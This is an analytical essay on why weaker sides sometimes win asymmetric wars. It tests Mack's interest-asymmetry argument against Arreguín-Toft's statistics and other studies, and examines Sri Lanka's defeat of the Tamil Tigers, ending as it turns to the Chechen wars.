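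A distant power may still start such a war if it doesn't know how tough its enemy is. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the insurgency is fragile and a 20 per cent chance that it is hardy. A fragile insurgency has a 15 per cent chance of collapsing each month, and a hardy one has a 2 per cent chance. The average chance of collapse is then 12.4 per cent a month, above the 10 per cent the distant power needs to keep fighting. But each month without a collapse makes it more likely that the insurgency is hardy. After about seven months, the estimated chance of collapse falls to 10 per cent and the distant power gives up, although it was never in danger of defeat. The home government would keep going even if it knew the insurgency was hardy, because 2 per cent is still twenty times what it needs.

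Asako takes the chance of defeat as given, but in a real war it depends on people and supplies. Suppose the insurgents have 10,000 fighters, lose 500 a month and recruit 200, so they run out in about 33 months. Suppose they also face extinction, so their stake is 1,000 and their staying power is 200 months. Neither side will concede before the insurgents run out of fighters, so the outcome depends on replacement rates.

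Determination matters only if it changes those rates of loss and recruitment. If desperation brings in 450 recruits a month, the insurgents last 200 months, and at 500 they can last indefinitely. The same calculation applies to the stronger side. An army of 100,000 that loses 3,000 soldiers a month and replaces 1,000 is gone in 50 months, however much its government has at stake.

The figure of 33 months also depends on the government being able to go on killing 500 fighters a month when only a few thousand are left. If it instead kills 5 per cent of the remaining fighters each month, the insurgents' losses shrink along with their force, and their numbers level off at 4,000, where 5 per cent equals the 200 they recruit. Insurgents who hide well might survive at that size for decades without coming any closer to winning. To finish them, the government has to cut off their recruits or get much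 better at finding them.

### How doubt and tolerable terms shrink a stake

A stake of 1,000 gives people 1,000 months of staying power only if they are certain that conceding would destroy them. If they think there is a 1 per cent chance of that, and that they would otherwise lose nothing by conceding, their expected loss is 10 and they can hold out for ten months, as long as the distant power can. At 2 per cent they can hold out as long as the insurgents, and at 5 per cent thirty months longer.

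The percentage has to be the *extra* danger that comes from conceding. A government might believe it has a 30 per cent chance of destruction if it concedes and a 29 per cent chance if it fights. It has good reason to be terrified, but the one-point difference gives it only 10 months of staying power. Beliefs can also change during a war. A massacre of people who surrendered could raise the estimate of extra danger from 1 per cent to 50 overnight, which would raise staying power from 10 months to 500.

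People may not weigh a small chance of losing everything by simply multiplying its probability by the size of the loss. Maynard Smith had a related reason for thinking game theory applied more reliably to animals than to people. Food and injury both affect an animal's reproductive success, so a biologist can put them on one scale, but Maynard Smith saw no obvious way to do the same with money and death for people. The 1,000 here only illustrates a very large stake, and nobody has measured such a stake.

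The stake also depends on what the loser gets. When two birds fight over a territory, the prize in Maynard Smith's model is the difference in value between that territory and the next best one the loser could find. Levin likewise defines the prize as the payoff from winning minus the payoff from conceding. If victory is worth 1,000 to the home government and surrender means destruction, counted as zero, the stake is 1,000. But if the insurgents offer terms worth 950, the stake is only 50. Terms worth 985 would reduce the stake to 15 and the government's staying power to fifteen months, so the insurgents could outlast it after all.

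A weak side might therefore do better by asking for less. Abreu and Gul find that a side's bargaining strength falls as its demand rises, because a larger demand leaves the opponent with less to gain by accepting. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, gets a similar result when either side can unilaterally give up part of the prize. Such a concession can help the side that makes it if it weakens the opponent's reason to fight more than that side's own.

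But terms are worth only what people believe they will receive. If the government thinks there is an even chance that the insurgents will break their promise and destroy the government anyway, an offer of 985 is worth about 490 and the stake is back above 500. Insurgents with a record of breaking ceasefires would find it hard to shrink the stake by offering terms, even if their latest offer were sincere.

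### What the model leaves out

The model treats each side as one person with one stake, whereas Mack's explanation depends on quarrels inside the stronger side. Suppose 60 per cent of a country thinks the war is worth 1,000 and 40 per cent thinks it is worth 5. The average is 602, which suggests the country would fight for about fifty years at a cost of 1 a month. But if the doubters include most of the conscripts, or a party the government needs to pass its budget, the war could end much sooner. It could also last longer than the average suggests, because a ruler who expects to be executed after a defeat may keep fighting for a province that most of the country would give up.

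A government that believes it is fighting for survival will probably conscript more people and accept heavier losses, so its monthly cost, c, rises along with its stake, V. If V goes from 10 to 1,000 and c rises fiftyfold, the government's staying power only doubles, from ten months to twenty. That would match the staying power of the insurgents in the first example, though the government might well have destroyed them by then.

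## Do the statistics bear Mack out?

Despite Mack's doubts about statistics, Arreguín-Toft searched the Correlates of War data set, a standard list in political science, for wars since 1800 in which one side had at least five times the other's power. He compared power using his halved measure of population multiplied by soldiers. A conflict counted as a war if it killed an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle. His 2001 article lists 197 cases.

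In his 2005 book, Arreguín-Toft brings the total to 200. Strong sides won 71.5 per cent of them, so power clearly matters. But weak sides did better and better over time:

| Period | Wars | Weak side won or drew |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

Draws inflate these figures a little, because Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars, such as the Korean War, as losses for the strong side. If we leave out Korea and three other wars since 1950 that look like draws (India and Pakistan in 1965, Israel and Egypt in 1969–70, China and Vietnam in 1985–87), the weak side's share for that period falls from 51 to about 46 per cent, which is still far above the nineteenth-century figures.

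The power measure causes a stranger problem because it counts only people and soldiers. By that measure China was the strong side in the Second Opium War, so the British and French victory counts as a win for the weak. Israel's victory in the Six-Day War of 1967 does too. Neither war had much to do with exhaustion, and Mack complained about this sort of mixing.

The results also depend on the cutoff date for judging who won. The total of 200 includes Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003. The percentages add up only if both count as victories for the strong side, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. The 2001 list counts the Tamil rebellion of 1983–90 and the Chechen war of 1994–96 as failures for the strong side, but the home governments, Sri Lanka and Russia, both fought again later and won.

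### Three objections to Mack

Arreguín-Toft objects that a country's power is a poor guide to how much it cares about a war's result, as with Britain before the Boer War. He makes the same point about Vietnam, arguing that the United States limited its war because it feared Chinese intervention and a third world war, not because it cared little about the result. He also thinks North Vietnam's resolve came from nationalism and anger at the bombing, rather than from being the weaker side.

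This is a good objection to deducing stakes from power, but the rest of Mack's argument doesn't depend on that deduction. A strong side with little at stake may still tire first, whatever the reason its stake is small. Arreguín-Toft agrees that Mack is at his best when explaining how political trouble at home leads to defeat.

Arreguín-Toft also objects that Mack's explanation requires a long war but doesn't explain why some of these wars are long and others are over in weeks. Mack attributed the long ones to guerrilla warfare. Arreguín-Toft replies that weak sides don't always fight as guerrillas, and that some who do are beaten quickly.

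His last objection is that Mack's theory doesn't explain why weak sides won about four times as often in 1970 as in 1830. If a big gap in power produces a big gap in interest, and the gap in power stayed the same, they should have won about as often in both periods. Mack could answer that a similar gap in power doesn't mean a similar gap in interest, since Britain and France may have cared less about their colonies after 1945 than before. That's plausible, but he could then no longer work out what a country has at stake from its size.

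### Direct and indirect strategies

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation depends on how the two sides' strategies match. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's means of fighting by trying to destroy or stop its armed forces. An indirect strategy attacks the enemy's will to fight, which the weak side does through guerrilla warfare and the strong side through what he calls barbarism. He defines barbarism as the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by killing, torturing or imprisoning civilians, and includes bombing campaigns that continue to kill civilians after there is good reason to doubt that they work.

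| Strong side | Weak side | Expected winner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Strong side, quickly | Gulf War, 1991 |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weak side, slowly | Portugal in Guinea-Bissau |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weak side, slowly | German bombing of London |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Strong side | Russia in the Caucasus, 1830–59 |

When both sides take the same approach, nothing stops the bigger army from winning, but when they take opposite approaches, the weaker side avoids its attacks and the war drags on. In the Caucasus, for example, Russian columns suffered heavy losses in the beech forests of Chechnya until they cut down thousands of trees. They could then bring up heavy artillery and destroy the mountain strongholds.

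Guerrilla warfare depends on the enemy's restraint, because guerrillas can't defend particular places and must leave their farms and families in the enemy's hands. After the British captured Bloemfontein in March 1900, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender, and faith in British civility persuaded them to fight on as guerrillas. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children later died in British concentration camps. Arreguín-Toft thinks guerrilla warfare can bring prohibitive losses against an enemy that wants to destroy the whole people.

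His results support him at first sight. Strong sides won 76 per cent of the same-approach wars, while weak sides won 63 per cent of the opposite-approach ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years against 2.69. Strategies changed during some wars, and when he counts each phase separately, weak sides won 23 per cent of the same-approach phases and 78 per cent of the opposite-approach ones. Foreign help doesn't explain the pattern, because weak sides that got none were still three times as likely to win with an opposite approach as with the same one.

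But the 63 per cent comes from only 22 opposite-approach wars in the article's list, of which the strong side failed to win 14. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 43 to 80 per cent.

Several wars are also surprisingly missing from the 22. The list puts Algeria, French Indochina and the Soviet war in Afghanistan among the same-approach wars, which strong sides are supposed to win. It puts the American war in Vietnam there too, although Arreguín-Toft describes it in a footnote as an opposite-approach war. So most of the defeats that prompted Mack to write are exceptions to Arreguín-Toft's rule, at least as he classified them. Arreguín-Toft might say that France won militarily in Algeria, since he thinks barbarism can win a war but ruin the peace that follows. But then something other than the match of strategies decided who ended up with Algeria.

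The rising trend is also a problem for him. Opposite-approach wars rose from 5.9 per cent of the total in 1800–49 to 22.2 per cent in 1950–98, an increase of 16 points. By his own results, an opposite approach raises a weak side's chance of success by about 39 points, from 24 to 63 per cent. The change in strategies should therefore have raised the weak side's overall success rate by about 6 points, but the rate rose by 39.

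Most of the rise happened in wars where both sides took the same approach. In the article's list, weak sides won or drew 2 of about 30 such wars before 1850, and 12 of 30 after 1950. Arreguín-Toft attributes the trend to guerrillas copying Mao while the great powers prepared for tank battles in Europe. That mismatch may well have happened, but it can't be the main reason for the rise.

### Does strategy replace interest?

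Arreguín-Toft says his theory sets the conditions under which Mack's mechanism works, and he doesn't claim to have refuted Mack. The mismatch in strategies causes an unexpected delay, during which the strong side's public or elite turns against the war. Leaders who promised a quick victory have to escalate or look incompetent. He therefore advises governments to prepare their people for a long war even against a very weak enemy.

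On this account, strategy explains why the war is long, and interest explains why a long war wears down the strong side. A five-year delay would exhaust a distant power that can hold out for ten months, but would hardly trouble a home government that can hold out for a thousand. Arreguín-Toft doesn't separate distant powers from home governments, so his average may combine strong sides that delay would exhaust with others that could wait it out.

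Strategy also depends on the stake. If Mack was right that fighting for survival makes people more tolerant of brutal methods, governments with the most to lose will use barbarism more often, and some of the apparent effect of strategy will be due to the stake.

Patricia Sullivan, a political scientist, offers another explanation of why some wars end quickly, based on what the strong side wants. Some aims need only brute force, such as seizing territory or removing a government, while others need the enemy to comply, such as making it stop supporting a rebellion. According to the summaries of her work in Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, major powers' interventions with brute-force aims lasted 15 months on average, and 75 per cent succeeded. Those that depended on compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half achieved their main aim.

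Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) is the best-known version of the argument. According to the University of Georgia's *Power play*, she analysed all 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. Her model was right in 80 per cent of cases. It gave the Soviet Union a 7 per cent chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 per cent chance in the 1991 Gulf War. She agreed that strategy and resolve also matter.

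Her findings fit Mack fairly well. When victory requires the enemy's consent, how much a strong side must sacrifice to win depends on how much the enemy is willing to suffer, and the strong side can badly underestimate the sacrifice needed. But nearly all her cases involve powers fighting far from home, so we can't tell from them whether a government fighting at home would have held out longer in the same position.

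Civil wars are better evidence about home governments. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, compare irregular civil wars, in which rebels fight as guerrillas, with conventional ones between regular armies. The irregular wars last significantly longer, and governments tend to win them, while rebels do better in conventional wars. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that delay itself favours the weak, but they are what we would expect if delay mainly hurts strong sides that can go home.

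But guerrillas may lose civil wars simply because they started out weaker, since rebels usually resort to guerrilla war because they can't afford tanks. Some home governments also lose long guerrilla wars. The 14 strong-side failures in Arreguín-Toft's opposite-approach wars include those of the governments of Cuba in 1959 and South Vietnam in 1960–65.

### Foreign armies and home governments

*Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, is the most direct comparison, covering 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. It found that a government was more likely to lose if it was a foreign occupier, if the insurgents had outside support, or if its own army was highly mechanised. Differences in power and type of government explained little.

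Mack would predict the result about occupiers, but stakes don't have to be the explanation. Lyall and Wilson's main argument is about information. Soldiers who drive through a district in armoured vehicles meet fewer villagers than soldiers on foot, so they learn less about who the insurgents are. Foreigners have the same trouble, because they often don't speak the language or know the families. An occupier could care enormously about winning and still lose for this reason, and we can't distinguish this explanation from Mack's with a statistic that records only whether an army is foreign.

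Later research has left the argument about vehicles unsettled. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, used new data for 1989–2016 and found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed. If vehicles leave soldiers with worse information, we might expect mechanised armies to kill more civilians, although their extra fighting power could offset that. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* draws on the experience of American and British units in Iraq to argue that we have to consider an army's equipment together with how the army uses it.

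The research organisation RAND got a different result about foreign troops. *Paths to Victory* (2013) covered all 71 insurgencies completed since the Second World War, according to Small Wars Journal's *Lessons from Modern Insurgencies* (2013). Foreign troops fought alongside the government in 28 of the cases RAND compared. The government won 14 of those 28, which was no different from its record in the other cases, according to The Strategist's summary, *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context*.

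RAND and Lyall and Wilson may both be right, because a foreign army that helps a local government is different from one that rules the country itself. When a distant power loses the will to continue and goes home, the local government still has everything to lose but may no longer have the means to fight. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study of 89 insurgencies, supports this. According to Inside Defense, it found that governments tend to outlast insurgents, mainly because they are stronger and better organised. Governments do better without outside support, but tend to lose if they depend on it and it stops partway through the war.

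*Paths to Victory* also comes closest of these studies to addressing the question of will. According to The Strategist, three factors were present in every government win and never appeared together when the insurgents won. They were clear commitment and motivation from the local government and its forces, flexibility, and success in cutting off the insurgents' money, fighters and supplies.

No government in the sample won without being committed, but commitment alone wasn't enough. This agrees with the arithmetic of replacement, in which insurgents who can replace their losses may last indefinitely, even against an enemy that will never concede. It also casts doubt on any simple link between stakes and effort, since a regime may face destruction and still have officers who steal their soldiers' pay.

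RAND's result is less conclusive than it sounds. Researchers who know how a war ended can easily judge the winning army committed and a collapsed army poorly motivated. An army can also lose motivation because it is losing, in which case poor motivation is partly a result of defeat rather than a cause.

### Is it really about democracy?

Most of the distant powers that lost famous small wars were democracies, so some writers blame democracy. Gil Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) examines France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. He argues that an educated middle class won't accept the brutality or the casualties that victory would require. Mack thought the burden on the public mattered more than moral objections.

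Lyall (2010) argues in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* that such studies can't support their conclusion. Most of them look only at democracies, so they can't show that dictatorships do any better. Democracies have also usually fought insurgents abroad, as colonial powers or occupiers, while most dictatorships have fought rebels at home. If occupiers lose more often, democracies will too, even if voters make no difference. Lyall matched campaigns since 1800 that were similar in other respects and found no relationship between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war.

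This supports Mack's view that dictatorships can't escape the problem, and it suggests that where a government is fighting matters more than how it came to power. Arreguín-Toft adds that governments change how they rule during wars anyway. For example, the United States interned Japanese Americans after Pearl Harbor, and Stalin rehabilitated the Orthodox Church.

Still, *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) reports that democracies seem less likely to win a war the longer it lasts. Some of this may be a selection effect. If democracies mostly start wars they expect to win quickly, their long wars will be the ones they misjudged, and losing those wouldn't mean that voters' impatience was the cause. The finding is also about wars in general, while Lyall's is about insurgencies.

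### The trouble with measuring stakes

None of these studies measures what each side stood to lose, independently of what happened in the war. Arreguín-Toft uses "interest" and "resolve" interchangeably because he thinks they always rise and fall together. RAND measures commitment, which is closer to resolve. Lyall and Wilson record whether an army is foreign. Mack's argument depends on a larger stake making a side more willing to keep fighting, which these studies assume.

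Researchers can't infer how much each side had at stake from who won, because interest asymmetry would then fit every war. The number of people a government mobilised is only a slightly better measure, because a government may mobilise few people for a vital war that it expects to win easily, or many for a minor one that it is unwilling to lose.

A fairer test would measure the stakes as they stood before the fighting started. Researchers could record whether the territory is legally part of the country, how many of the country's own people live there, whether the insurgents want a province or the whole state, and whether the leaders would have anywhere to go if they lost. But such an index would have been misleading for Algeria, which would have scored as home territory in 1954. Only repeated polling could have detected the later change in French opinion, and few of the wars since 1800 have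 any polls.

Even with perfect measurements of stakes, the statistics could mislead because rebels choose whom to fight. *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* makes this point about types of government, arguing that the result people expect affects whether they rebel. The same should be true of stakes. Suppose 50 groups are considering a revolt against distant powers and another 50 against governments that will obviously never leave. Forty of the first group revolt and 20 win. In the second group, only the four with unusually good mountains or a rich ally revolt, and two win. Half the revolts succeed in each group, so a researcher who only counted wars would conclude that stakes made no difference. Yet the determined governments kept control in 48 cases out of 50, compared with 30 out of 50 for the distant powers.

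This bias would hide the advantage of fighting for survival, while judging stakes by results would exaggerate it. Nobody knows which error is larger in the existing data. One way to avoid both is to study insurgents who fought a foreign army and their own government in the same territory within a few years. Such cases are rare, but the Tamil Tigers are one.

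## Why did Sri Lanka outlast the Tamil Tigers when India did not?

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, usually called the Tamil Tigers, fought for a separate Tamil state in the north and east of Sri Lanka. The Sri Lankan government fought them on and off from 1983 and destroyed them in May 2009. India sent an army to the island in 1987, fought the same insurgents and withdrew in 1990 without defeating them. India was far more powerful than Sri Lanka, so based on power alone we would expect the opposite result.

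The conflict grew after Sri Lanka became independent from Britain in 1948. Governments led by the Sinhalese majority made Sinhala the only official language in 1956 and later restricted the number of Tamils at universities. In July 1983 the Tigers killed thirteen soldiers in an ambush, and rioters then killed at least 2,500 Tamils, according to *The Taming of the Tigers* (Beehner, Collins and colleagues, 2017), a study from the US military academy at West Point. The Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, eliminated or absorbed the rival Tamil groups. His fighters carried cyanide capsules to swallow if captured.

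Sinhalese officials told the West Point team they felt that the Sinhalese were under siege and in danger of extinction. India has about seventy million Tamils, more than three times Sri Lanka's population. The Tigers demanded only part of the island, so a Sinhalese state could have survived their victory. But the government had no other country to withdraw to, and many of its supporters believed that far more than two provinces was at stake.

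### India's thirty-two months

India had armed and trained Tamil militants, partly to push the Sri Lankan government into a deal before the violence spread to India's own state of Tamil Nadu. In July 1987 the two governments signed an accord, and India sent a peacekeeping force to disarm the militants. The Tigers refused to disarm, and within months the peacekeepers were fighting them for Jaffna, the main Tamil city. The Tigers then retreated into the jungle to fight as guerrillas.

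Nearly 100,000 Indians served in Sri Lanka over 32 months and 1,166 died, Ambassador Sujan Chinoy said at a webinar held by the Indian defence institute IDSA. That is about 36 deaths a month for a country of roughly 850 million people.

Ranasinghe Premadasa, who became Sri Lanka's president in January 1989, depended on Sinhalese nationalists and wanted the Indian troops out. His government secretly supplied the Tigers with weapons to use against them. V.P. Singh, who became India's prime minister that December, had called the troops' presence "wrong", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Violence Complicates Indian Army Pullout*. Eurasia Review's *IPKF Withdrawal And India-Sri Lanka Relations* says Singh's government thought the force was damaging trust with a small neighbour. The last Indian troops left in March 1990.

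Much of this matches Mack's account of a distant power, including the criticism at home and the change of government. But India also lost Sri Lanka's permission to be there. The Sunday Guardian argues that India had described the mission as friendly assistance, so it had no argument for staying when Premadasa invoked the accord and asked it to leave. A country that thought its survival depended on northern Sri Lanka would probably have found one. India didn't hold an official commemoration for its dead until November 2025, according to The Tribune's *Army Chief Gen Dwivedi to lead first-ever official commemoration of Operation Pawan*.

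The Sri Lankan army lost 5,390 soldiers in its final campaign alone, according to the Defence Ministry. Relative to population, that is about 200 times India's loss, even though the campaign lasted 34 months, only slightly longer than India's deployment. Sri Lanka clearly tolerated far heavier losses than India ever suffered. The comparison is imperfect because the Tigers mostly hid from the Indians after losing Jaffna, whereas in 2006–09 they tried to hold territory.

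### How the government won

Mahinda Rajapaksa won the presidency in November 2005 with the support of Sinhalese nationalists. The ceasefire Norway had brokered in 2002 was already breaking down. In July 2006 the Tigers blocked a water supply at Mavil Aru in the east, and the army's operation to reopen it grew into a full offensive. The army took the east by July 2007 and the Tigers' capital, Kilinochchi, in January 2009.

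The army that did this was much larger than before. The Diplomat's *How Sri Lanka Won the War* (2015), by the defence writer Peter Layton, gives these figures:

| | Before the campaign | By 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Army personnel | about 120,000 | more than 200,000 |
| Recruits | fewer than 3,000 a year | 3,000 a month |
| Soldiers trained for small jungle teams | 1,500 | more than 30,000 |

Sri Lanka's government raised the armed forces' budget by about 40 per cent and spent around 4 per cent of national income on defence. Ashok Mehta, a retired Indian general, puts average defence spending at $1.74 billion, or 17 per cent of all government expenditure. Mehta (2010) also reports in *Sri Lanka's Ethnic Conflict* that desertion fell by half.

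The Tigers bought most of their weapons abroad and kept them on large cargo ships at sea, beyond the navy's usual reach. Between 2006 and 2008 the navy destroyed or captured eleven of these ships, with more than 10,000 tonnes of supplies, including 80,000 artillery rounds and 100,000 mortar shells. It sank one near Australia's Cocos Islands, over 3,000 kilometres away. Mehta thinks this campaign did more than any other single military action to shift the war in the government's favour.

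The Tigers had already split by then. In April 2004 their eastern commander, known as Colonel Karuna, broke away with about 6,000 fighters. He later gave the army information about the Tigers' camps and leaders, and became a government minister.

Foreign governments also helped Sri Lanka. China provided about $1 billion a year in grants and loans, while Pakistan, Iran, Libya and Russia offered other finance, including credit for oil and arms. The United States gave a coast guard ship and a naval command system, and India supplied intelligence on the cargo ships. Some 32 countries banned the Tigers, who had been raising about 60 per cent of their money abroad.

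In February 2009, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others called for a ceasefire to let civilians escape. The government agreed only to brief pauses and rejected Prabhakaran's attempt to arrange a surrender to a third party. It kept foreign journalists out of the combat zone and expelled every international aid organisation from the north except the Red Cross, which had to leave before the last battle. The army killed Prabhakaran and most of the remaining Tiger leaders in mid-May.

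### Will, numbers, a split and foreign help

Those who explain the victory by political will can cite these refusals as evidence. Shashikumar's *Lessons from the War in Sri Lanka* (2010) lists eight "fundamentals" of victory. The first is Rajapaksa's determination to eliminate the Tigers, and others include no negotiations, no ceasefire and telling the international community to "go to hell".

This account relies heavily on what the winners said about themselves. Mehta doubts that the government meant to destroy the Tigers from the start. He thinks it began the northern offensive to open a road to Jaffna, hoped to weaken the Tigers enough to make them negotiate, and raised its aims when their resistance crumbled. If he's right, much of the resolve that later seemed to explain the government's success was a result of that success. Layton disagrees and dates the decision to annihilate the Tigers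 to 2006.

In *Size Still Matters*, Lalwani (2017) attributes Sri Lanka's victory mainly to superior numbers and equipment. He compares six periods of the war and finds that material strength explains the results better than strategy or skill. Excluding the exceptional years 2007–09 weakens this relationship but does not eliminate it.

The casualty figures support him. The Defence Ministry said that 22,000 Tigers died after July 2006, or about 650 a month, while the army lost about 160 a month and eventually recruited 3,000 a month. Mehta thinks the Tigers had only about 15,000 trained fighters at the start, so they conscripted very heavily, the ministry counted some civilians as fighters, or both. The Tigers did force families to hand over recruits, including children, but they had only about 300,000 active supporters to draw on. At these rates, they would have run out of fighters however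 determined they were.

Karuna's defection had made the shortage worse. About a quarter of the Tigers came from the east, and Colombo Telegraph reports that the group lost these experienced fighters and that eastern recruitment then fell sharply. The army also gained Tamils who could enter Tiger territory and report back. A Sri Lankan officer told Beehner's team that the army would have won without the split, but he had an obvious reason to credit the army.

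*How Did the Sri Lankan Government Beat the LTTE* (2010) quotes Major Niel Smith, who attributes the Tigers' collapse to "cumulative external and internal forces". India's change of policy is good evidence that external forces mattered. According to Mehta, the Sri Lankan army had the upper hand in 1987, but India intervened and ended its campaign. In 1991 a Tiger suicide bomber assassinated the former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi, and by 2006 India was helping the Sri Lankan army. Sri Lanka's stake was similar in both campaigns. Even in 2009, the army waited for India's election results on 16 May before launching its final assault.

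The Tigers also chose a bad strategy. They wanted other countries to recognise their state, so they defended its territory with trenches and artillery against an army many times larger. Prabhakaran hoped foreign governments would step in. One Sri Lankan commander told the West Point team, "If the LTTE had continued with its guerrilla war, they'd still be fighting."

For this reason Ilankai Tamil Sangam, a Tamil diaspora association, objects to calling the victory a counterinsurgency success. It sees the conflict as a fairly ordinary war between two sides that each held territory. The objection has merit, and it makes 2009 weak evidence that protracted war fails against a government that cannot withdraw, because the Tigers had largely stopped fighting a protracted war before they lost. Earlier, after losing Jaffna in 1995, they had retreated into the jungle, and the next year they overran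 the army base at Mullaitivu. In 2000 they took Elephant Pass, the land route to Jaffna, in a defeat for the army that Mehta compares to Dien Bien Phu.

### Why the same stakes led to talks in 2002

The government's stakes were much the same in 1995 and 2002, yet it negotiated both times. Marks writes in *Sri Lanka* that the Tigers forced it in 2002 to accept a ceasefire and a de facto Tamil state. The economy had shrunk in 2001. A government fighting at home can evidently tire of a war, and anyone judging in 2002 might have counted Sri Lanka as a success for the weaker side.

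Sri Lanka held on in the north after losing Elephant Pass, whereas France left Indochina after Dien Bien Phu. The government had no road to Jaffna, so it supplied a garrison of 40,000 there by sea and air at enormous expense. This is probably the best evidence that stakes mattered. High stakes kept the government in the war through repeated failures, so it was still fighting when the Tigers split, India changed sides and China offered money. India had withdrawn its own troops by then.

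The talks also make sense if we consider the terms. In December 2002 both sides agreed to explore a federal system, in which Tamils would govern themselves inside a single country. That would have cost the government much less than partition, so it had less reason to fight. By 2006 the Tigers had abandoned the federal idea and assassinated the foreign minister, and a suicide bomber had badly wounded the army commander. Shashikumar counts 3,800 Tiger violations of the ceasefire between 2002 and 2005, against 350 by the government. Many Sinhalese could reasonably conclude that no agreement would hold. (Mehta points out, in fairness to the Tigers, that no government had ever offered them a constitutional package either.)

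So the perceived stake may have risen between 2002 and 2006, although the island and the Tigers' demands were the same. The split and the foreign help had also raised the chance of winning, which should make a government fight harder even if its stake is unchanged. The timing of recruitment suggests that the better odds mattered a great deal. About half of the army's 80,000 new soldiers joined in 2008, after it had won the east, rather than in 2006, when trust in the Tigers collapsed. A bigger budget may explain some of that delay.

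Electoral politics also explains some of the change. Rajapaksa's opponent in 2005 was Ranil Wickremesinghe, the prime minister who had negotiated the ceasefire. Mehta thinks Wickremesinghe lost largely because the Tigers boycotted the election. If they had let Tamils vote, Sri Lanka might have kept negotiating even though its stakes in the war were the same.

### The civilians

As the Tigers retreated in early 2009, they took a huge number of Tamil civilians with them as human shields. In early April the government officially estimated that 70,000 people were still trapped. The government's camps eventually held about 300,000. The Tigers shot at people who tried to leave, and soldiers reportedly fired on some of them too. The government said on 27 April that it had stopped using heavy weapons, but satellite images indicated that the shelling continued into May.

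The UN Secretary-General's Panel of Experts wrote in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the final months of the war. The government disputes this and puts deaths in the final phase at 9,000, according to Pinney's *Can the Sri Lanka Army be Described as a Counterinsurgency Force?*. There is no exact count, partly because the government had removed nearly everyone who could have counted the dead.

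Layton argues that brutality explains little about the victory, because civilians were 34 per cent of those killed in the whole war, compared with 61 per cent in Iraq. But in his figures soldiers were 29 per cent of the dead, and Sri Lanka's defence secretary said that about 23,000 soldiers died. Together these numbers imply that only about 27,000 civilians died in 26 years. If the UN panel's upper figure is right, more civilians than that died in the last few months alone, and Layton's comparison fails.

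Beehner and colleagues conclude that countries struggle to win such wars if they follow international norms. Their case doesn't clearly show that the worst of the killing was necessary. By late January 2009, the Tigers had already lost their ships, the east and their capital, and the army commander, General Fonseka, was saying that 95 per cent of the war was over. The bombardment that followed probably made the victory faster and more complete, and it may have kept the leaders from escaping.

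In January 2026 the UN human rights office reported that sexual violence by state forces was "part of a deliberate, widespread, and systemic pattern of violations", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Sri Lanka* (2026). A UN project now holds more than 105,000 items of evidence about abuses, but the government has declined to engage with it, according to Tamil Guardian's *UN report condemns Sri Lanka's 'entrenched' impunity*. The latest UN report, from September 2026, covers the government of Anura Kumara Dissanayake, who took office in 2024 promising justice. It notes some high-profile arrests, according to The Morning's *UN human rights report urges robust accountability and institutional reforms* (2026), but Human Rights Watch's *UN Finds Little Progress on Justice in Sri Lanka* (2026) stresses how few cases have moved forward.

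Most Sinhalese supported the war to the end despite its brutality, as Mack would expect of people who thought their survival was at stake, and Rajapaksa won re-election eight months after it ended. But the government hid the worst of the brutality, so we can't know how voters would have reacted if they had seen all of it.

The state had also been brutal when the enemy was Sinhalese. Around 1990 it crushed a revolt by a Marxist party in the south, killing an estimated 50,000 people, many of them civilians. That suggests a threat to the regime was enough to provoke brutality, without any fear for the survival of a people. Having little at stake didn't reliably restrain soldiers either. Indian troops killed patients and staff at Jaffna's hospital in October 1987, even though India's survival was never in question.

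### Has the defeat lasted?

No organised Tamil insurgency has returned in the seventeen years since. Even the winners had expected some guerrilla war to continue. Mehta argues that none did because Prabhakaran had concentrated his leaders and fighters in one shrinking pocket, with no plan for dispersing them. The main Tamil party dropped its demand for a separate state and asked for regional autonomy instead.

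Mehta also wrote in 2010 that the government had brushed aside the cause of the insurgency. Sri Lanka still has one of the world's largest standing armies, although it has no land border and no serious foreign enemy. E-International Relations' *Military Governance in Post-War Sri Lanka* argues that the army remains so large because the state uses it to control the Tamil-majority provinces. It's hard to tell how much of the quiet there comes from the Tigers' destruction and how much from the army's continued presence.

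## Why did Russia lose the first Chechen war and win the second?

Chechnya is a republic in the North Caucasus, on Russia's southern border. It had about a million people in the early 1990s, and Russia had about 148 million. Russia invaded in December 1994 and gave up in August 1996. It invaded again in the autumn of 1999 and won, though it didn't formally end the operation until April 2009.

Only three years separated the wars, and many of the same Chechen commanders fought in both. Russia was a home government each time, since it regarded Chechnya as its own territory. It still lost the first war, so governments that can't leave don't always outlast insurgents.

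### The first war

Chechnya declared independence in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Chechens had good reason to fear rule from Moscow, because Stalin had deported the whole people to Central Asia in 1944, and a large share of them died. Aslan Maskhadov, the rebels' chief of staff and later Chechnya's president, was born in exile.

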